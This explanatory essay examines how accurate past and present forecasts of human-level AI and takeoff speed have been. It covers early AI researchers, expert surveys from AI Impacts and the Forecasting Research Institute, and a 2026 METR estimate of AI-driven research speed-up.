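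Four founders of AI, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, proposed in 1955 that ten people spend two months of the following summer studying the subject at Dartmouth College. They hoped for a "significant advance" on making machines use language, form concepts, solve problems and "improve themselves". The forecast was badly wrong, although Armstrong and colleagues thought it would have seemed the most reliable one available, because the four had built computers, knew the theory and had divided the problem sensibly.

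The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI when he attacked the field in a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that early successes would lead to grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Muehlhauser began his study suspecting that Dreyfus had been wrong, but he found that the report's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers had hardly answered them.

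We remember Dreyfus because he turned out to be right, so this one comparison doesn't show that outsiders forecast better. In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube had also attacked AI, and Muehlhauser found the first four chapters of Taube's book so unpersuasive that he stopped reading.

### Who gets into the record

Muehlhauser asked whether AI's history of hype was a reason to discount present forecasts. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerated that hype, as they did with Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do. After 1973, few experts expected human-level AI within a few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter"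 in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn colleagues against promising too much.

The search found only three forecasts that individuals published between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other, all by extrapolating computing power. Most AI researchers published no date for success in those decades, so they were not repeatedly predicting that it was twenty years away.

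Muehlhauser then sorted the 65 forecasts by individuals in an edited version of the collection.

| Source of the forecasts | Number |
|---|---|
| the earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s | 18 |
| people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011–2012 | 23 |
| everyone else | 19 |

He printed 29 for the last group, but only 19 makes the total 65 and fits his statement that the other three groups supplied about 70% of the forecasts.

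The futurists discussed the singularity on the same mailing lists, including the Extropians' list where Yudkowsky defended his 1996 arithmetic, or were in regular contact with people who did. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, but most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a site created by Yudkowsky's institute. The institute also organised the search for forecasts. Muehlhauser thought that searchers from other circles, such as the machine-learning community, might have found quite different forecasts.

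People who expect AI soon also have more reason to publish a date. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 20 expect human-level AI within twenty years and 80 expect it later. If half of the first group and one in twenty of the second publish forecasts, the published record will contain ten early forecasts and four late ones. Early dates then make up 71% of the record, although only 20% of the field expects AI that soon.

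Something like this probably happened in the 1960s. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not mention how soon human-level AI would come. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulating networks of nerve cells within the next decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Similarly, about two-fifths of the 67 computer scientists surveyed in 1972 chose more than fifty years, an answer that was still not wrong in 2022. Armstrong's procedure reduced any survey to its median answer, so all 67 responses would have counted as one forecast, the same as a single journalist's prediction.

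Good, Minsky and some of the 1990s futurists, including Yudkowsky, published dates that were too early. The futurists' other dates have not passed yet. We can't tell from this collection how well calibrated AI researchers were, because it leaves out most of them and few of those included gave probabilities.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids part of this problem by asking people who would not otherwise have published a forecast. AI Impacts has run four such surveys since 2016, listed in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells them to assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work.

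| Survey taken | Respondents | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts published its latest survey results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake.

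If the 90% who did not reply had different views, the dates could be too early or too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But the researchers who ran the survey think they reached too few people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these conferences. The heads of those companies expect faster progress than most experts do, so including more of their staff would probably have made the dates earlier.

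The change in the dates over time is more informative than any one date. If nothing surprising happens, each year without human-level AI should push the median slightly later. Instead, it moved 19 years earlier in eight years, so the respondents must have seen much more progress than they expected, unless the later samples contained more optimists. The largest shift came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew its sample from two conferences, while the 2024 sample came from six publication venues, so a small part of the change may come from whom AI Impacts asked.

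The respondents' answers also depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, instead of every task, the date for an even chance was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the December 2024 survey. The last of these is 56 years later than the date for every task. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, since occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that can do all the tasks should be able to do all the occupations. Because the two questions describe nearly the same event, the group can't be well calibrated about both.

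The median year in a survey of AI timelines is estimated from fitted curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, making judgements at both steps. Adamczewski preferred to report a range. In his reanalysis, machines able to do all human work have a 20% chance of arriving by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Headlines about a single year leave out this uncertainty. For example, respondents in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but also a 10% chance by 2027, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

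### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that should eventually provide better evidence about calibration. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, with many questions that can be settled within a few years. For instance, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. Both forecasts can be checked in 2030, whether or not human-level AI exists by then.

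The panel's experts disagree widely. In 2025, a quarter of them gave a probability of at least 81% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. If AI solves one by the deadline, the result will favour a forecast of 81% over a forecast of 30% by 2.7 to one (0.81/0.30). If it doesn't, the result will favour the 30% forecast by 3.7 to one (0.70/0.19).

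In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Its standard was demanding, requiring AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", who have performed unusually well in past forecasting competitions.

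These dates seem close to those from AI Impacts, but they leave out the 20% chance that the AI does not arrive this century. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or about 63%, which must happen after 2050.

The institute has itself misworded a result of this kind. It asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. It first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post. The difference matters because panelists could all answer 23% and still be certain that a majority would not choose "rapid".

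### Which way the errors run

Forecasters have not always been wrong in the same direction.

| Forecaster | Event | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962–1970 | an ultraintelligent machine or intelligence explosion | too early |
| Moravec, 1988 | a $10 million computer doing 10 trillion operations a second before 2010 | correct, with years to spare |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | transhuman AI, probably by about 2010 | too early |
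| Christiano, 2022 | at most an 8% chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 | it won |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | the pace of AI progress during 2025 | too early |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2016–2024 | high-level machine intelligence | open, with each survey giving an earlier date |

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early, since human-level AI has not yet arrived. Forecasts of computing power did well. In the 2020s, some careful forecasters, including Christiano and Eli Lifland, expected AI to take longer to master difficult mathematics than it did.

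These errors are compatible because a test measures one ability, which developers can train a model for directly, while human-level AI needs every important ability at once. If there were ten such abilities, each with an independent 90% chance of being ready by a given year, the chance of all ten being ready would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. A forecaster could therefore be too cautious about most of the abilities and still be too optimistic about human-level AI. In practice, one advance often improves several abilities together, so the effect is smaller, but it is still a good reason not to treat success on tests as proof that human-level AI is near.

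AI forecasts are not always too early, so pushing every new one later is also a mistake. Doing so in 2021 would have made forecasts about the Olympiad less accurate. Moving every date earlier in response to the Olympiad would have worsened *AI 2027*'s predictions for the following months, which already overestimated the pace of progress. A past error is most useful for correcting forecasts of the same kind of event by people using the same kind of reasoning.

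### Opinions about takeoff speed

Very few group forecasts concern takeoff. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012–13 in which experts expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050 and superintelligence less than thirty years later. "Less than thirty years" rules out very little, because it includes both a takeoff of one day and one of twenty-nine years, which would be slow on Bostrom's own scale.

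AI Impacts has asked more directly how likely the feedback argument is to be broadly correct. In its wording, the argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, there would be a speed-up of more than tenfold within five years. Of the 299 people who answered this question in the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, only 9% put the probability above 80%, and another 20% put it between 61% and 80%.

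The larger figure of 53%, which Hastings-Woodhouse reported as the share who thought the speed-up at least 50% likely, includes the 24% who chose the category from 41% to 60%, some of whom may have meant less than 50%. It is safer to say that about three in ten researchers thought the argument more likely right than wrong, about a quarter were near even odds and almost half thought it probably wrong. They did not find it far-fetched, but the survey measured opinion, and nobody will be able to grade the answers until AI does nearly all research. The question was also about a speed-up over years, so even people who answered "quite likely" need not have expected a takeoff of days or weeks.

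The accuracy of forecasts about when human-level AI will arrive doesn't show how accurate forecasts of takeoff speed are. The latest survey's median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2042. If it arrives that year, the forecast will have been correct whether superintelligence follows in a week or in fifty years.

Measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development comes closer to testing the forecasts. On 5 November 2026 METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate.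 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Kokotajlo thought recent evidence suggested that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Most people worried about such risks still expected them in a few years rather than a few months, and Mother Jones noted that their circle is small. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was also alarmed, is married to Christiano, so their warnings are not fully independent.

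At twice the usual pace, ten years of progress would take five, which is far short of the tenfold speed-up in the AI Impacts question. A single measurement also can't show whether the pace is still rising. If METR repeated the work a year later with the same tests and again found a factor of about two, AI would seem to have given research a one-time boost. A factor of four or eight, without a matching increase in computing power or staff, would be the first good evidence from inside a company that the feedback was accelerating.
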